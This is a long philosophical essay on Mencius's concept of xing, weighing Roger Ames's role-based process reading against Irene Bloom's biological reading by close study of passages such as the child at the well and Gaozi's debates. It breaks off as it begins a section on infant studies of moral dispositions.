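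But the sprouts Mencius lists are feelings, and a feeling is not a relationship. The boy was his grandmother's grandson before he felt anything about it, and would still be her grandson if he felt nothing. Ames could say that the feeling and the relationship are two aspects of one thing, which only philosophers separate. That is plausible for the boy and his grandmother, but less so for the onlooker at the well, who may never have met the child.

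### Why Ames reads Mencius this way

Part of Ames's case comes from the word *xing*. Its link to *sheng*, life or growth, suggests something in motion. A swimmer in the *Zhuangzi* provides better evidence. He calls his ease in the water his *xing*, but he calls his feeling of safety on dry land, where he was born, his *gu*, which Robins translates in *Your Xing and What You Do* as "initial conditions". So at least one early writer used *xing* for what a man had become, in explicit contrast to how he started. Robins would translate *xing* as "spontaneous character", which isn't far from Ames's view. The sinologist Robert Gassmann also complains that talk of "human nature" reads European debates into the Chinese ones.

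The swimmer doesn't quite prove Ames's point, however. On Robins's account, swimming became the man's *xing* when it became spontaneous, and a trait he had shown spontaneously from birth would also qualify. Mencius also contrasts the legendary sage kings Yao and Shun, who had their goodness by *xing*, with the founders of two later dynasties, who returned to it (7B33). If *xing* were an achievement, Mencius should have used the word for the founders, who had to work for their goodness, rather than for Yao and Shun, who apparently did not. "Returned" also implies that the founders had something to go back to.

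Ames also appeals to early Chinese ideas about what the world consists of. On the Greek view he describes, an oak has a substance or essence that stays the same while the tree changes. This essence makes it an oak and not an elm, and includes its purpose. Ames finds a very different view in the *Book of Changes*, an ancient divination manual whose commentaries describe ceaseless birth and growth. He reads it as describing a world of events more than of things. He contrasts a leg, which is a thing, with walking, which is an event, and on his account a person is more like walking.

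From this standpoint, talk of human nature looks like a mistake that the American philosopher John Dewey warned against. We pick one feature out of a continuing process and then treat it as the cause of the process. William James similarly observed that people say today's cold comes from the climate, although "climate" is only a name for a certain group of days. The warning is a good one, since we explain very little about a woman's kindness by saying that she has a kind nature. But a run of cold days in Siberia does have causes that existed before it, such as the latitude and the distance from the sea. Something in people may likewise come before their kindness and help to cause it, and pointing to a bad habit of speech doesn't rule this out.

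It is also hard to know how much of this cosmology Mencius believed, since he never quotes the *Changes*. James Behuniak's book *Mencius on Becoming Human* tries to reconstruct a common worldview from the *Changes*, the *Zhuangzi*, the Guodian manuscripts and other early texts. A reviewer admires the result but grants that Confucian texts rarely discuss such matters, so any account of Mencius's metaphysics remains speculative. Behuniak argues, and the reviewer agrees, that the burden of proof falls on anyone who thinks Mencius departed from what his contemporaries took for granted.

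This is reasonable, but Mencius's contemporaries give Ames little support. Gaozi, Xunzi and the author of the Guodian text *Xing zi ming chu* presumably shared the common worldview, if there was one, and all three used *xing* for what people have from birth. Evidently they could believe that the world consists of processes and still believe in an inborn endowment.

Mencius may have had a separate word for something like an essence. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's notes, the *qing* of a thing is what it must be to count as that kind of thing, while *xing* emphasizes traits that develop and that are, in a broad sense, biological. The notes describe this interpretation as controversial. If it is right, Ames has good reason to deny that *xing* means a static essence, though he would not welcome the word "biological".

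His remaining reason is how much Confucians say about cultivation, and a conversation in 6B2 supports him well. Cao Jiao asks Mencius whether everyone can become a Yao or a Shun. He has heard that King Wen was ten feet tall and King Tang nine, and he himself is over nine feet tall (the Chinese foot was shorter), yet all he does is eat grain. Mencius tells him that height has nothing to do with it. If he wears Yao's clothes, speaks Yao's words and does what Yao did, he will simply be Yao. He can begin by walking slowly behind his elders, because the way of Yao and Shun is nothing more than being a good son and a good younger brother.

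Ames takes the saying that everyone can become a sage to mean that ordinary people can find real significance in everyday activities, rather than the usual reading that everyone has the same inborn potential. Mencius's advice to Cao Jiao fits Ames's reading, since it concerns family roles and never mentions anything inside him. But Mencius also says that anyone *can* walk slowly and some people don't, so he is still assuming an ability that everyone shares.

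In 4B19 Mencius says that the difference between human beings and animals is slight, and that common people throw it away while gentlemen keep it. Ames's reading explains why a person can fail at being human. It explains "keep" less well, because people can keep only what they already have. The importance of cultivation doesn't settle the dispute between Ames and his critics, because Graham thought that nature needs a healthy environment, and Xunzi wrote more about teachers and practice than Mencius did, but neither concluded that *xing* is an accomplishment.

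### Bloom's reply

Irene Bloom, who later translated the *Mencius*, answered Ames in "Mencian Arguments on Human Nature (Jen-hsing)" (1994) and followed it with "Human Nature and Biological Nature in Mencius" (1997). In a 2002 collection edited by Alan Chan, Ames's chapter, "Mencius and a Process Notion of Human Nature", comes directly before Bloom's, "Biology and Culture in the Mencian View of Human Nature". Bloom holds that Mencius had in mind a humanity that all people share, and that this humanity has a biological basis.

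"Biological" can mislead, because Mencius knew nothing about genes or evolution. Larry Arnhart, a political theorist who sides with Bloom, gives a more modest account in his blog post *The Confucian Way (5)* (2010). He says that people are not born good, but are born with tendencies that develop into goodness in favourable conditions. Arnhart thinks Ames's fear of "essentialism" is mistaken. He says that biologists from Aristotle to Darwin have recognised that individuals vary and that much about a species is contingent, but have still found tendencies that recur among its members. For example, a breeder can expect most sheepdog puppies in a litter to want to chase sheep without believing that the breed has an eternal essence.

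This reply is strong because Ames usually attacks a much more rigid view. In 2017 he objected to the assumption that *xing* is a "universal, inborn, fixed, self-sufficient endowment" that programs people to be good. A common humanity with a biological basis has to be universal and inborn, but it doesn't have to be fixed, and it certainly doesn't have to be self-sufficient, since the barley in Mencius's analogy needs rain to grow.

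A biological nature can also be social. Ants and wolves are naturally social, as Eric Schwitzgebel remarks in *Human Nature and Moral Development*, and a solitary ant or wolf is an aberration. A wolf needs a pack to live as wolves do, but it is a pack animal before it belongs to any particular pack. So even if Ames is right that people become human only in relationships, they may still share a nature that suits them to relationships.

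Some scholars think the whole biological approach is anachronistic. *Interiority, Human Nature, and Exegesis in Mencius* reports Michael LaFargue's complaint that scholars treat human nature in the *Mencius* as a "psychobiological scientific entity". LaFargue would like them to ask first what worried Mencius, and whether Mencius derived his values from his view of human nature or the other way round. The same complaint could be made against Arnhart, who follows Donald Munro in listing six points on which Mencius agrees with the sociobiology of E. O. Wilson, including the importance of kin and a bias towards one's own group. But Ames borrows from Dewey and James, who are hardly closer to ancient China than Wilson is. He admits in *Zoetology* that a heavy-handed pragmatist reading would distort Chinese philosophy as badly as a Christian one.

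Both sides claim Graham as an ally. Ames calls him a teacher and friend who pointed the way to the narrative model, while Arnhart lists him with Bloom. Graham's appeal to a healthy environment gives the surrounding world a part in making people what they are, as Ames wants. But Graham also allows that a thing may never show a trait it has by nature. If a thing's nature were an achievement, it could not include a trait that never appeared, so Graham is closer to Bloom on this point.

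Ames's later essays suggest an answer to Bloom. He thinks people's identities emerge only as their relationships deepen over a lifetime, so we would learn very little about who anyone is from an inborn tendency common to everyone. Rosemont and Ames add that talk of a shared human nature plays down how much people differ. This is a fair point about persons, since a biographer of Confucius would write far more about his travels and his students than about his being human. But Bloom can agree with all of it, because the dispute is about what Mencius meant by *xing*, and Mencius might have used the word for the inborn tendencies that everyone shares.

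### "Not welded on from outside"

In D. C. Lau's 1970 translation of 6A6, which Pan quotes, the four virtues are not "welded" on to me and "are in me originally". In the wording Hu takes from Lau, they do not "give me a lustre from outside". The Chinese verb comes from metalwork, and in both versions Mencius denies that anyone adds virtue to a person as a smith adds something to metal.

Bloom can take this at face value. Everyone has the beginnings of virtue to start with, and nobody has to put them there.

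Ames could reply, more ingeniously, that a baby's relationships are part of what it is from the first day, so whatever it gets from them does not come from outside. The welding image would then count against Xunzi, who compares moral training to straightening wood with steam and a press frame, but not against a role ethicist. Mencius also says in the same chapter that people get these virtues if they seek them and lose them if they let them go, which would be an odd thing to say about a fixed essence.

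However, Mencius draws the line between inside and outside in a different place two chapters earlier, in 6A4. Gaozi says that righteousness is external because he treats an old man as his elder on account of the man's age. Mencius asks whether the righteousness is in being old or in the person who treats the old man as an elder, and he evidently expects the second answer. If he thought of the relationship as a single whole, with nothing outside it, he would have no reason to ask which person the righteousness is in. So 6A6 fits Bloom better, although Ames is right that it doesn't describe anything fixed.

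Pan raises a related difficulty for the Chinese scholar Yang Zebo, whose view Pan compares to Ames's. Yang identifies human nature with something that takes shape in a person's mind over time, and Pan asks whether people have a nature before that happens. If they do, Yang hasn't told us what it is. If they don't, a newborn baby has no human nature, which is hard to reconcile with Mencius's remark (4B12) that a great man is one who has not lost his newborn heart. Ames would answer that a newborn already has a place in a family and a readiness to grow. But then he needs to explain why Mencius admired the baby's *heart*, since cruel and kind babies alike can have a place in a family.

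### People as one kind

The chapter with the barley, 6A7, also claims that things of the same kind are all alike. Mencius asks why we should doubt this only of human beings, since the sage and he are of the same kind. He quotes a saying that a man who makes sandals without knowing the size of the feet will at least not make baskets, because feet are alike all over the world. People's mouths share a taste for Yi Ya's cooking, their ears for the music of master Kuang, and their eyes for Zidu's good looks. Mencius thinks it would be strange if hearts alone had nothing in common. He says that all hearts like order and righteousness, which please them as meat pleases the mouth, and that the sages were the first to discover this.

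This is Bloom's best passage, because feet and mouths are plainly biological examples. Ames replies that Confucians generalise from particular cases and stay ready to revise their generalisations, rather than sorting the world into natural kinds with strict identities. A sandal-maker works in the same way, since he knows only the feet he has seen and no two match exactly. Appreciating a great cook also takes some experience, so a common taste in food may be partly an achievement.

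All of this is true, but Bloom's argument doesn't require feet to be identical. The sandal-maker can guess what a stranger's foot is like because feet are alike before anyone puts sandals on them. If hearts are like feet in this respect, people share something before culture shapes them.

The passage is even harder for Behuniak to explain. His dissertation, *Mencius on becoming human* (2002), argues that *renxing* is a disposition shaped by culture and history rather than a nature shared by all humans at all times. Yet Mencius says that he is of the same kind as sages he believed had lived many centuries before him. In 4B1 he adds that Shun was an eastern barbarian and King Wen a western one, that they lived more than a thousand years apart, and that what they did in the central states matched like the two halves of a tally. Behuniak could reply that the match was in their *conduct*, which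 is something people achieve. But if culture and history shaped the two men's dispositions so deeply, the match would be a remarkable coincidence.

### What the gentleman calls nature

The passage that best supports Ames's reading is 7B24, which has two lists. The first contains the mouth's liking for flavours, the eye's for colours, the ear's for sounds, the nose's for scents and the body's for rest. Mencius says these are *xing*, but *ming* comes into them, so the gentleman doesn't call them *xing*. *Ming* is "decree" or "fate", the part of life not up to us. The second list contains benevolence between father and son, righteousness between ruler and minister, ritual between guest and host, the wise man's understanding of worthy people, and the sage's relation to the way of Heaven. Mencius says these are *ming*, but *xing* comes into them, so the gentleman doesn't call them *ming*.

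This looks like practical advice. Eating well depends a good deal on luck, and a man shouldn't demand fine food just because wanting it is his nature. Whether father and son get on also depends on luck, but a son shouldn't use bad luck as an excuse to stop trying. According to legend, Shun's father tried to murder him.

Two things in the passage favour Ames. The gentleman *decides* what to call his nature, which sounds like forming a character rather than reporting what he was born with. Most of the second list also places virtue in relationships between people in particular roles, such as a guest and a host. From this chapter alone, we might well conclude that a gentleman's nature consists of the relationships he commits himself to.

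But Mencius says in his own voice that the appetites *are* *xing*, before he tells us what the gentleman calls them. The gentleman's choice of words doesn't remove the appetites from his nature, just as a woman who says that her bad temper isn't really her still has a bad temper. Likewise, *xing* is involved in benevolence whether or not he says so. The chapter therefore seems to describe both a range of inclinations that everyone has and a gentleman's decision about which of them to endorse. Bloom is right about the inclinations, and Ames is right about the decision.

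Mencius returns to the gentleman's nature in 7A21, where he uses *xing* as a verb for what a gentleman makes his nature. The verb fits Ames's reading, but the rest of the sentence is harder for him to explain. Mencius says that great success adds nothing to this nature and that living in poverty takes nothing away. He has just said that a gentleman would enjoy ruling the whole world but would not make it his nature. Ruler is a role, and one of the five basic relationships depends on it. Ames could answer that family roles matter more to a person than offices do, and Mencius would probably agree. But a nature that high office can't increase is still hard to reconcile with one that always changes with its circumstances.

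### Growth in a direction

Ames accepts that people start with a propensity for growth. But a boy raised among thieves can also grow. He can cultivate a light touch and better timing, and he may be a loyal friend to the rest of the gang. If the propensity were only a capacity to change, it would be like the whirling water in Gaozi's comparison, which Mencius rejected.

Ames thinks some kinds of growth are better than others. He says our native beginnings need protection from loss and injury. Talk of injury makes sense only if some ways of developing suit a thing better than others, so his view seems to require that these beginnings already have a direction.

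Ames could say that the direction comes from the relationships and not from the child. But the child must bring something to those relationships that a puppy does not. A couple might bring home a baby and a puppy in the same week, and feed, cuddle and scold them both. Twelve years later the child can apologise to a neighbour and help to arrange his grandfather's funeral, and the dog can't. Ames would point out that the couple treated the two differently, and no doubt they did. But some people treat their dogs very much like children, and the dogs still don't learn to do these things.

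This doesn't show that the baby was born with anything moral. Gaozi and Xunzi would say that children are just much better at learning than dogs. To show that human nature has a moral direction, Mencius also needs his claim that people become kind more readily than they become cruel, and nobody can establish that by studying the word *xing*.

However, Ames's own comparisons leave room for an inborn direction. Walking is an activity, not a thing, and it needs ground, but a baby has legs suited to walking before it walks. Ames also uses the way farmers grow new plants from pieces of old ones as a model of how a person continues a family line. A piece of potato does carry on the life of its parent, but it grows into a potato plant in whatever field it grows.

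Perhaps Ames's real objection is to a built-in destination. In Aristotle, an acorn has an end, the full-grown oak, which explains its growth from the beginning. Behuniak likewise thinks that Mencius would have been a revolutionary in his own time if he had regarded human development as driven by an end. But something can have a direction without having a destination. Water runs downhill, but whether it ends up in a lake, a rice field or the Yellow River depends on the land it runs through. Behuniak himself says that each passing arrangement of things has a propensity that influences what comes next without determining it, and Tang Junyi defined *xing* by the direction of a life.

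So Ames could grant that everyone starts out inclined to care for others, and add that only a life among particular people determines how that inclination develops. This would be a sensible reading of Mencius and would keep most of what is attractive in the narrative model, but it would be very close to Bloom's reading. Ames would have to give up the claim that *xing* is an accomplishment *instead of* an endowment, since the inclination would be universal and inborn, and Mencius includes it in *xing*.

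Ames would not automatically have to give up the role-constitution thesis. When he denies that anything remains once we take away a person's relationships, he means a self, a soul or an individual who is who we really are, and a mere inclination is none of these. He could say that an inclination makes a person possible without being part of the person, as a slope makes a river possible without being part of the river.

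That comparison fails because Mencius finds the inclination still at work in grown men. It does not disappear into the finished character after infancy, the way a seed disappears into a plant. King Xuan was already a ruler when he spared the ox, and he did it before he understood why.

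## Are the sprouts independent of social relations, and do they make a self?

King Xuan had spent years among parents, tutors and courtiers before he pitied the ox, so his pity does not show where pity comes from. The argument against Rosemont and Ames requires that people do not get their compassion from their roles and that compassion is part of what a person is. Both premises are still in doubt. Mencius often describes the beginnings of virtue as feelings for a parent or an elder brother, which makes it harder to believe that moral feeling comes before roles.

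### What "pre-social" can mean

People can mean at least three things when they call a disposition "pre-social":

- It is *early*: a person has it before any contact with other people.
- It is *untaught*: nobody produced it by instruction, example, reward or punishment.
- It is *general*: it is a response to anyone in a certain condition, and not only to one's own mother or king.

A trait can have one of these features without the others. A boy's beard is untaught but not early, since it appears years after he has become a son and a pupil. A nurse's calm at the sight of blood is general, because it doesn't matter whose blood it is, but she had to learn it. A newly hatched duckling follows its mother without being taught, but this behavior isn't general, because it follows only her.

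A duckling that follows its mother would have followed a farmer if he had been the first large moving thing it saw. So its tendency to follow does not come from its relationship with her, even though she is the one it follows. Likewise, a child's feeling for its parents could be entirely about that relationship without coming from it.

The argument would still work if compassion first appeared at the age of six, like second teeth, as long as roles had not produced it. But showing that compassion is untaught is not quite enough to show that roles did not produce it. In Rosemont and Ames's broad sense of "role", a baby has one from birth, and it might come to love its mother simply because she feeds and holds it. She would not have taught it to love her, but its love would still come from living as her child.

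### Loving one's own parents

In 7A15 Mencius says that people can do some things without learning and know some things without having to think. Every toddler knows to love its parents and, when a little older, to respect its elder brothers. He identifies this love with benevolence and this respect with righteousness, and adds that we need only extend them to the whole world.

The feelings in 7A15 are untaught, but a toddler has already had a year or two of care, and both feelings are for members of the child's own family. Concern for everybody comes last, when these feelings are extended. This fits Rosemont and Ames's view. If people begin by loving their parents and only later come to care about strangers, the onlooker's alarm at the well might be a distant result of his life as a son. The idea also has a Confucian precedent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Youzi, a disciple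 of Confucius, who considered being a good son and respecting one's elders to be the root of goodness.

However, Mencius does not always start with the family. King Xuan's compassion began, as far as we know, with an ox. In 7B31 Mencius says, without mentioning parents, that all people have things they cannot bear, and that benevolence comes from extending this reaction to the things they *can* bear. The onlooker at the well sees the child suddenly, so he has no time to extend anything. The family is probably only one of the places where benevolence begins.

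The historian Cai points out that in early Confucian accounts, young children are strongly attached to their parents, but adults love them only sporadically. If the role of son produced the love, we might expect the opposite, since a man of fifty has been a son for much longer than a toddler has. Mencius seems to have noticed this decline too, since in 6B3 he quotes Confucius praising Shun for still yearning for his parents at fifty, which would be strange praise if most sons did. Rosemont and Ames could answer that a toddler lives the role more intensely because it needs its parents for everything. That is true, but a toddler needs whoever looks after it, and an orphan may cling to an aunt in the same way. So the role seems to have more influence on whom the child loves than on whether it loves anyone.

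Mencius ties virtue to the family most tightly in 4A27. He says the *shi* of benevolence is serving one's parents and the *shi* of righteousness is obeying one's elder brother. Wisdom is knowing these two things and not abandoning them, ritual is giving them a measured and attractive form, and music is taking joy in them. The encyclopedia translates *shi* as "core", which makes serving one's parents the centre of benevolence. Law prefers "fruitful substance", and other scholars use "manifestation". If either of these is closer to the meaning, benevolence is expressed in serving one's parents but could also be expressed elsewhere.

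On any of these translations, 4A27 is about the grown virtues, not the sprouts. A tennis player's skill is largely skill with a racket, even though it developed from quick reflexes that have little to do with rackets. Similarly, benevolence might be mainly a matter of family roles even though compassion, the sprout it grows from, is not.

### A nephew and a neighbour's baby

Mencius's conversation with Yi Zhi (3A5), a follower of Mozi, is the hardest to reconcile with the child at the well. They talk through a go-between. Mozi's followers believed in cheap funerals, but Mencius has heard that Yi Zhi gave his own parents an expensive one. Yi Zhi defends himself by citing the Confucian saying that the ancient rulers cared for people as if tending a newborn baby. He takes this to mean that we should love everyone equally, although in practice we begin with our parents. Mencius asks whether he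 really believes that a man loves his brother's child no more than his neighbour's baby.

Mencius then says that Yi Zhi is relying on a special feature of one case, which is that a baby crawling towards a well is not at fault. He evidently thinks that one can be alarmed for any innocent baby and still love one's nephew more. This seems right. An uncle would pull any innocent baby back from a well but would lie awake only over his nephew's fever, so his reaction to a single emergency doesn't show that he loves his nephew more.

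It is less clear whether these are two dispositions or one. Mencius says that Heaven gives each thing one root, and he complains that Yi Zhi gives it two. *One or Two Roots* (Xie 2022) collects several explanations of this remark. Zhu Xi thought that love has its root in our parents, because everyone is born of them, and that people extend it to others in differing degrees. In his view, Yi Zhi regards his parents as mere passers-by who happen to come first. A modern commentator whom Xie quotes identifies the root with the heart instead. On this reading, Yi Zhi's problem is that he takes guidance both from his heart and from doctrines unrelated to it. Xie compares Yi Zhi to someone caught in the conflict that the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick found between self-interest and the good of all.

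If Zhu Xi is right, all our concern for others grows out of one relationship, which strongly supports Rosemont and Ames. If the root is the heart, love for a parent and alarm for a stranger's child both come from the same heart. The second explanation fits the rest of the conversation better, because Mencius goes on to discuss what comes from the heart.

Mencius supposes that in ancient times some people did not bury their parents but threw the bodies into a ditch. Later the sons passed by and saw that foxes had eaten the bodies and flies were sucking at them. The sons broke out in a sweat and looked away. Mencius says the sweat came from their innermost hearts and was not for other people to see. They then went home for baskets and spades. 1000-Word Philosophy treats the story as Mencius's example of the sprout of respect, with the sons reacting to their failure to respect their parents.

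The burial story is better evidence about origins than the child at the well. Nobody in it has learned that sons should bury their parents, so they can't be sweating because they have broken a rule about burial. But they are sons, and Mencius does not ask whether they would have sweated over a stranger's body. Neither example shows a feeling that is clearly both untaught and general, because the sons' horror may not extend to strangers and the alarm at the well may have been taught. The burial story is also only a guess about prehistory, which Mencius needs in order to defend Confucian funerals.

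Mencius comes closest to describing a person outside society in 7A16. The young Shun lived deep in the mountains among trees and rocks, with deer and boars for company, and was hardly different from the wild men there. But when he heard one good word or saw one good deed, it was as if a river had burst its dam. The word or deed had to come from somebody, so Shun's goodness appeared only after some social contact. But one good word or deed teaches little, and Shun is unlikely to have learned more about goodness from his father, who tried to murder him. A legend can't show that people are really like this, but it does show that Mencius thought other people could release a person's goodness without having put it there.

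### Is righteousness inside or outside?

If Mencius held that right action must come from an inner feeling, that would be evidence against the view that a self is made entirely of roles. Many scholars find this idea in 6A4, where Gaozi says that benevolence is internal and righteousness is external. Gaozi loves his own younger brother but not the younger brother of a man from Qin, so he says the love depends on himself. But he treats an old man from Chu as an elder, just as he does the old people of his own family, so he says this treatment depends on their age. He compares it to calling a white thing white. Mencius objects that we don't treat an old horse as we treat an old man. He adds that he enjoys a Qin man's roast meat as much as his own, and asks whether this makes his enjoyment external too.

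On the usual reading, which Graham, Lau and Bryan Van Norden share, Mencius and Gaozi disagree about motives. Mencius thinks that treating an old man properly is righteous only if one does it out of respect, while Gaozi thinks the proper treatment is enough.

Brys (2022), in *The Difference Between Ren and Yi*, objects that Gaozi would then be missing the point, since he never describes a righteous act that someone performs without respect. Brys finds a better explanation in another manuscript from the Guodian tomb, the *Liu De*. The *Liu De* also calls benevolence internal and righteousness external, but there "internal" means inside the household, not inside the heart. Father, son and husband are internal, while ruler, minister and wife are external. The wife presumably counts as external because she comes from another family.

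On this account, Gaozi and Mencius disagree about whether family relations affect what is righteous. Gaozi thinks they don't, because a man's age is a fact about him, like the colour of his hair, and calls for the same treatment whether or not he is a relative. Mencius thinks that being somebody's elder is a relation between two people, so the fact that a man is my uncle can itself be a reason for me to treat him with respect. Similarly, the roast gives a reason to eat it only to someone who enjoys it.

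The argument continues in 6A5 between Meng Jizi, who takes Gaozi's side, and Mencius's follower Gongduzi. Gongduzi says righteousness is internal because he is acting on his own respect. Meng Jizi asks him to imagine a villager who is a year older than his eldest brother. Gongduzi says he respects his brother more but would pour wine for the villager first, and Meng Jizi concludes that righteousness is not internal. Gongduzi has no answer, so he goes to Mencius, who suggests a counterexample. A man normally respects his uncle more than his younger brother, but when the brother plays the part of a dead ancestor at a sacrifice, the man respects the brother more because of the position he occupies. The villager likewise occupies a special position temporarily at the meal.

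Brys points out that the younger brother's position changes during the sacrifice but his age does not, so his position must be the reason for respecting him. Brys concludes that righteous acts, for Mencius, include at least those we owe to people who rank above us. If so, 6A4 and 6A5 do not support the idea that a moral act has to come from the right feeling. Relationships would provide reasons for acting without any help from an inner life, which would help Rosemont and Ames's case. But this argument concerns what justifies a role's demands, and a role could justify demands on a person without being part of what she consists of, just as a promise does.

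Gongduzi's first answer is hard to reconcile with Brys's reading. When Gongduzi says that righteousness is internal because he acts on his respect, he seems to be talking about what goes on inside him, not about his household. Another Guodian text says that benevolence arises from inside and righteousness from outside, and Brys himself doubts that its author had households in mind. Writers of the time therefore used "inside" in more than one way. Law compares six interpretations of the dispute and concludes that, at least in 6A5, it is about feeling. Meng Jizi thinks that our feelings are irrelevant to whether we have acted righteously.

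But Law also doubts that Mencius expects a man's feelings to move from his uncle to his little brother and back in an afternoon. Suppose a retired professor is too ill to collect an honour and sends a grandchild. A former student hands the child a souvenir with great care, but her reverence is for the professor. On Law's reading, Mencius can admit that a man may rightly serve the villager first while feeling more respect for his brother, and insists only that such cases depend on more basic ones, in which we honour the person we most respect. A recruit, for example, can correctly salute an officer he despises, but the salute would mean nothing if nobody ever respected an officer.

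If this is right, a role can redirect a person's respect almost at once, but only because the person can already feel respect. This does not show that people are born with that ability.

### Respect without a superior

Compassion requires only somebody in trouble, but respect seems to require somebody of higher rank, and rank comes with roles. For example, a boy cannot respect an elder brother if he does not have one.

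He could still have the disposition, though. A lump of salt that has never been near water is still soluble, and an only child might be ready to respect older children before she meets any at school. The other sprouts can't show without other people either. The beggar, for example, can refuse food out of disdain only because somebody has insulted him. So the sprouts are social in that they concern other people, but we can't infer from this whether they come from other people.

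It is also uncertain whether this sprout requires a superior. In 6A6 Mencius speaks of respect, but in 2A6 he uses a word that means something like declining or yielding. The comments on *The Heart of Deference*, a blog post about 2A6, give the example of saying "after you" at a door, or when two people want the same bowl of potatoes. We often say this to people of lower status, including children who have no idea that anyone might yield to them. Two strangers could say it without knowing which of them ranked higher.

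The post itself offers a different view, that the heart of deference defers to ritual. If a ritual requires a son to pass his father a cup of wine, he passes it whether or not his father wants any. This would explain how deference can underlie ceremonies as different as weddings and funerals, where people mainly feel joy or grief. But nobody can defer to a tradition that does not exist yet, so on this view deference could hardly come before social life.

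A commenter replies that people disposed to yield to *one another* could tell whether a ritual was good, and could even invent rules if they had none. This fits Mencius better, since he thinks ritual begins with deference. It would also help with Xunzi's difficulty about the first sages, because they would have had a reason besides a dislike of conflict to let others drink first. It is still doubtful that the disposition is untaught, since parents spend years telling their children to wait their turn. Of the four sprouts, compassion remains the best candidate for something people do not get from their roles.

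### From tendencies to a self

Even if compassion is both untaught and general, people might still have no self beneath their roles, because a collection of tendencies is not yet a self. A dog has tendencies too, such as chasing cats. Mencius also gives everybody the same four sprouts, so they can't be what makes Anna, the chemistry teacher, a different person from the old man next door. And a person's tendencies can conflict, in which case having them doesn't settle which one the person should follow. Mencius says in 6A10 that he loves both fish and bear's paw, a delicacy, and will give up the fish if he can't have both. He also loves both life and righteousness, and will give up his life if he can't have both.

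The heart described in 6A15 is a better candidate for a self. Gongduzi asks why some people become great and others petty when all are equally human. Mencius answers that great people follow the greater part of themselves and petty people the lesser part. Asked why they differ in this, Mencius contrasts the eyes and ears with the reflecting heart that Heaven has given us. If someone first takes a stand on this greater part, the lesser parts cannot take it away. Such a heart can hold out against hunger or fear, and it does not come from a teacher. It closely resembles the agent behind the act that Rosemont and Ames wanted to do without.

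Gongduzi could have asked his question a third time, however. If people become great by taking a stand on their hearts, who takes the stand? If the heart does, we still don't know why some hearts fail to. If somebody else does, the heart is something a self uses, not the self. Mencius's language in 6A11 suggests that somebody else does. He complains that people look for their lost chickens and dogs but not for their lost hearts, and whoever does the looking is presumably not the thing that is lost. But this may be only a figure of speech. Mencius clearly believed in a power to reflect, but he gives no account of an owner who decides when to use it.

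Reflection also requires a past to reflect on. When Mencius wants King Xuan to reflect, he reminds him of the ox, so the king must be able to remember the pity he once felt. This suggests that the best candidate for a self is a person with a history. Rosemont and Ames can readily accept such a self, since they describe a person as an event with a history, and most of King Xuan's history consists of being a son, an heir and Qi's ruler. But his role in the ritual for the bell called for the ox's blood, so a record of only his roles and how well he filled them would not explain why he asked for a sheep instead.

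So Rosemont and Ames are right that the sprouts do not amount to a self. But the argument against them requires only that compassion be a moral feature of a person. They could still object that compassion belongs to the human organism, as hunger does. The comparison is weak, because we don't think worse of a man for not being hungry at noon, but we think much worse of him as a person if he watches a child fall into a well and feels nothing. We may be partly blaming him for failing to learn something, but we would think no better of him if we found out that nobody had ever taught him to care.

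### Roles that shape feelings they did not create

These points suggest a position between Mencius's defenders and the role theorists, in which roles shape dispositions they did not create. Compassion makes a man feel that something is terribly wrong when a child is about to fall into a well, but it doesn't determine how long he should mourn his father or how much he owes a cousin. Roles determine these things, and in doing so they change the feeling, until a nurse's compassion for her patients is quite unlike a father's for his son.

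Mencius's comparison with learning a language fits this well, although he uses it to argue that a king needs good company (3B6). If a boy from Chu has one tutor from Qi while everybody around him speaks the language of Chu, he won't learn to speak like a man of Qi even if someone beats him every day. After a few years in Qi, no amount of beating would make him speak like a man of Chu. The people around the boy decide which language he speaks, but they can teach him one only because he already has the capacity to learn language.

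A compromise like this is only worth having if it helps with difficult cases, such as a person who comes to reject a bad role. Mencius once told the duke of Zou (1B12) that in famine years the old and weak among his people had died in ditches while his granaries were full, and that his officers had reported none of it. We can imagine that one of these officers collects the grain tax, as his father and grandfather did, and is good at it. Nobody has ever suggested to him that an officer should care about farmers. One winter he takes the last of an old woman's grain, can't sleep afterward, and resigns.

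Rosemont and Ames could say that the officer put another of his roles first, because he is also a son and the old woman reminded him of his mother. This is plausible, and it is close to Mencius's advice to treat the elderly in one's own family well and then do the same for other people's. But his role as a son covers only what he owes to his *own* mother. He would not lose sleep over somebody else's unless he could also feel for a woman he had no tie to. Life with his mother has no doubt shaped this feeling, but it now extends well beyond her. Rosemont and Ames could also say that a true officer protects the people, so he resigned out of loyalty to what his role ought to be. But in this case nobody in Zou thinks of the office that way, so he would have to get the idea from somewhere else.

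The middle position explains his resignation more easily. His office had trained his feelings without creating them, so they could still turn against it. It also explains why his colleagues stayed, because years of such work can blunt a person's compassion. The theory can explain both the man who resigns and the men who stay without fitting every possible outcome. It would be false if people took to starving old women as readily as they take to comforting them, since people in cruel offices would then feel no resistance to their work.

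The officer can leave this role without stepping outside all his roles. He is still a son and a neighbour when he resigns, and he may be a farmer by spring. Rosemont and Ames are right that nobody ever meets a person without roles. The case shows only that something in a man besides his roles could move him to give one up.

It is harder to say whether he is right to resign. People can also recoil from the duties of a good role. A medical student may feel sick at her first operation, and a new judge may hate sending a guilty man to prison. The student would be wrong to conclude from her nausea that surgery is wrong. The officer therefore has to reflect as well as feel. He might notice that a surgeon can explain to her patient why she is cutting him, while he had no explanation that the old woman could have accepted. But then he is judging his office by a standard that does not come from the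 office, as the externalist side of Ramsey's dilemma requires, and he cannot know from compassion alone whether that standard is correct.

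## What studies of infants show about inborn moral dispositions

Mencius claimed that people feel for others without anyone instilling the feeling in them. This is a claim of fact, so psychologists can try to test it, though no experiment could settle whether the tax officer was right to resign. Many have studied babies, who have had little time to learn anything from the roles they were born into.

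Research can test only part of the claim that human nature is good. Whether compassion is the beginning of a virtue, or a weakness that soldiers should be trained out of, depends on what we think virtue is. But research could show whether the feeling appears without teaching, and whether people take to kindness more readily than to cruelty. Mencius's claim would gain support if a stranger's distress troubled babies too young to have learned to care, and if babies from very different families reacted in much the same way. The claim would be weaker if babies showed concern only when their parents had rewarded it, or if they liked cruel characters as much as kind ones. Finding no concern in young babies would weaken it less, because a feeling can appear late without being taught.

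### Sprouts and modules

In 2010 the philosophers Owen Flanagan and Robert Anthony Williams compared the four sprouts with a modern theory that morality rests on several mental modules. A module is a mechanism that reacts quickly and automatically to one kind of event, much as people duck when something flies at their heads. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt and his co-author Craig Joseph had proposed five moral modules, which Haidt later called foundations. They respond to suffering, unfairness, disloyalty to one's group, disrespect for authority, and impurity.

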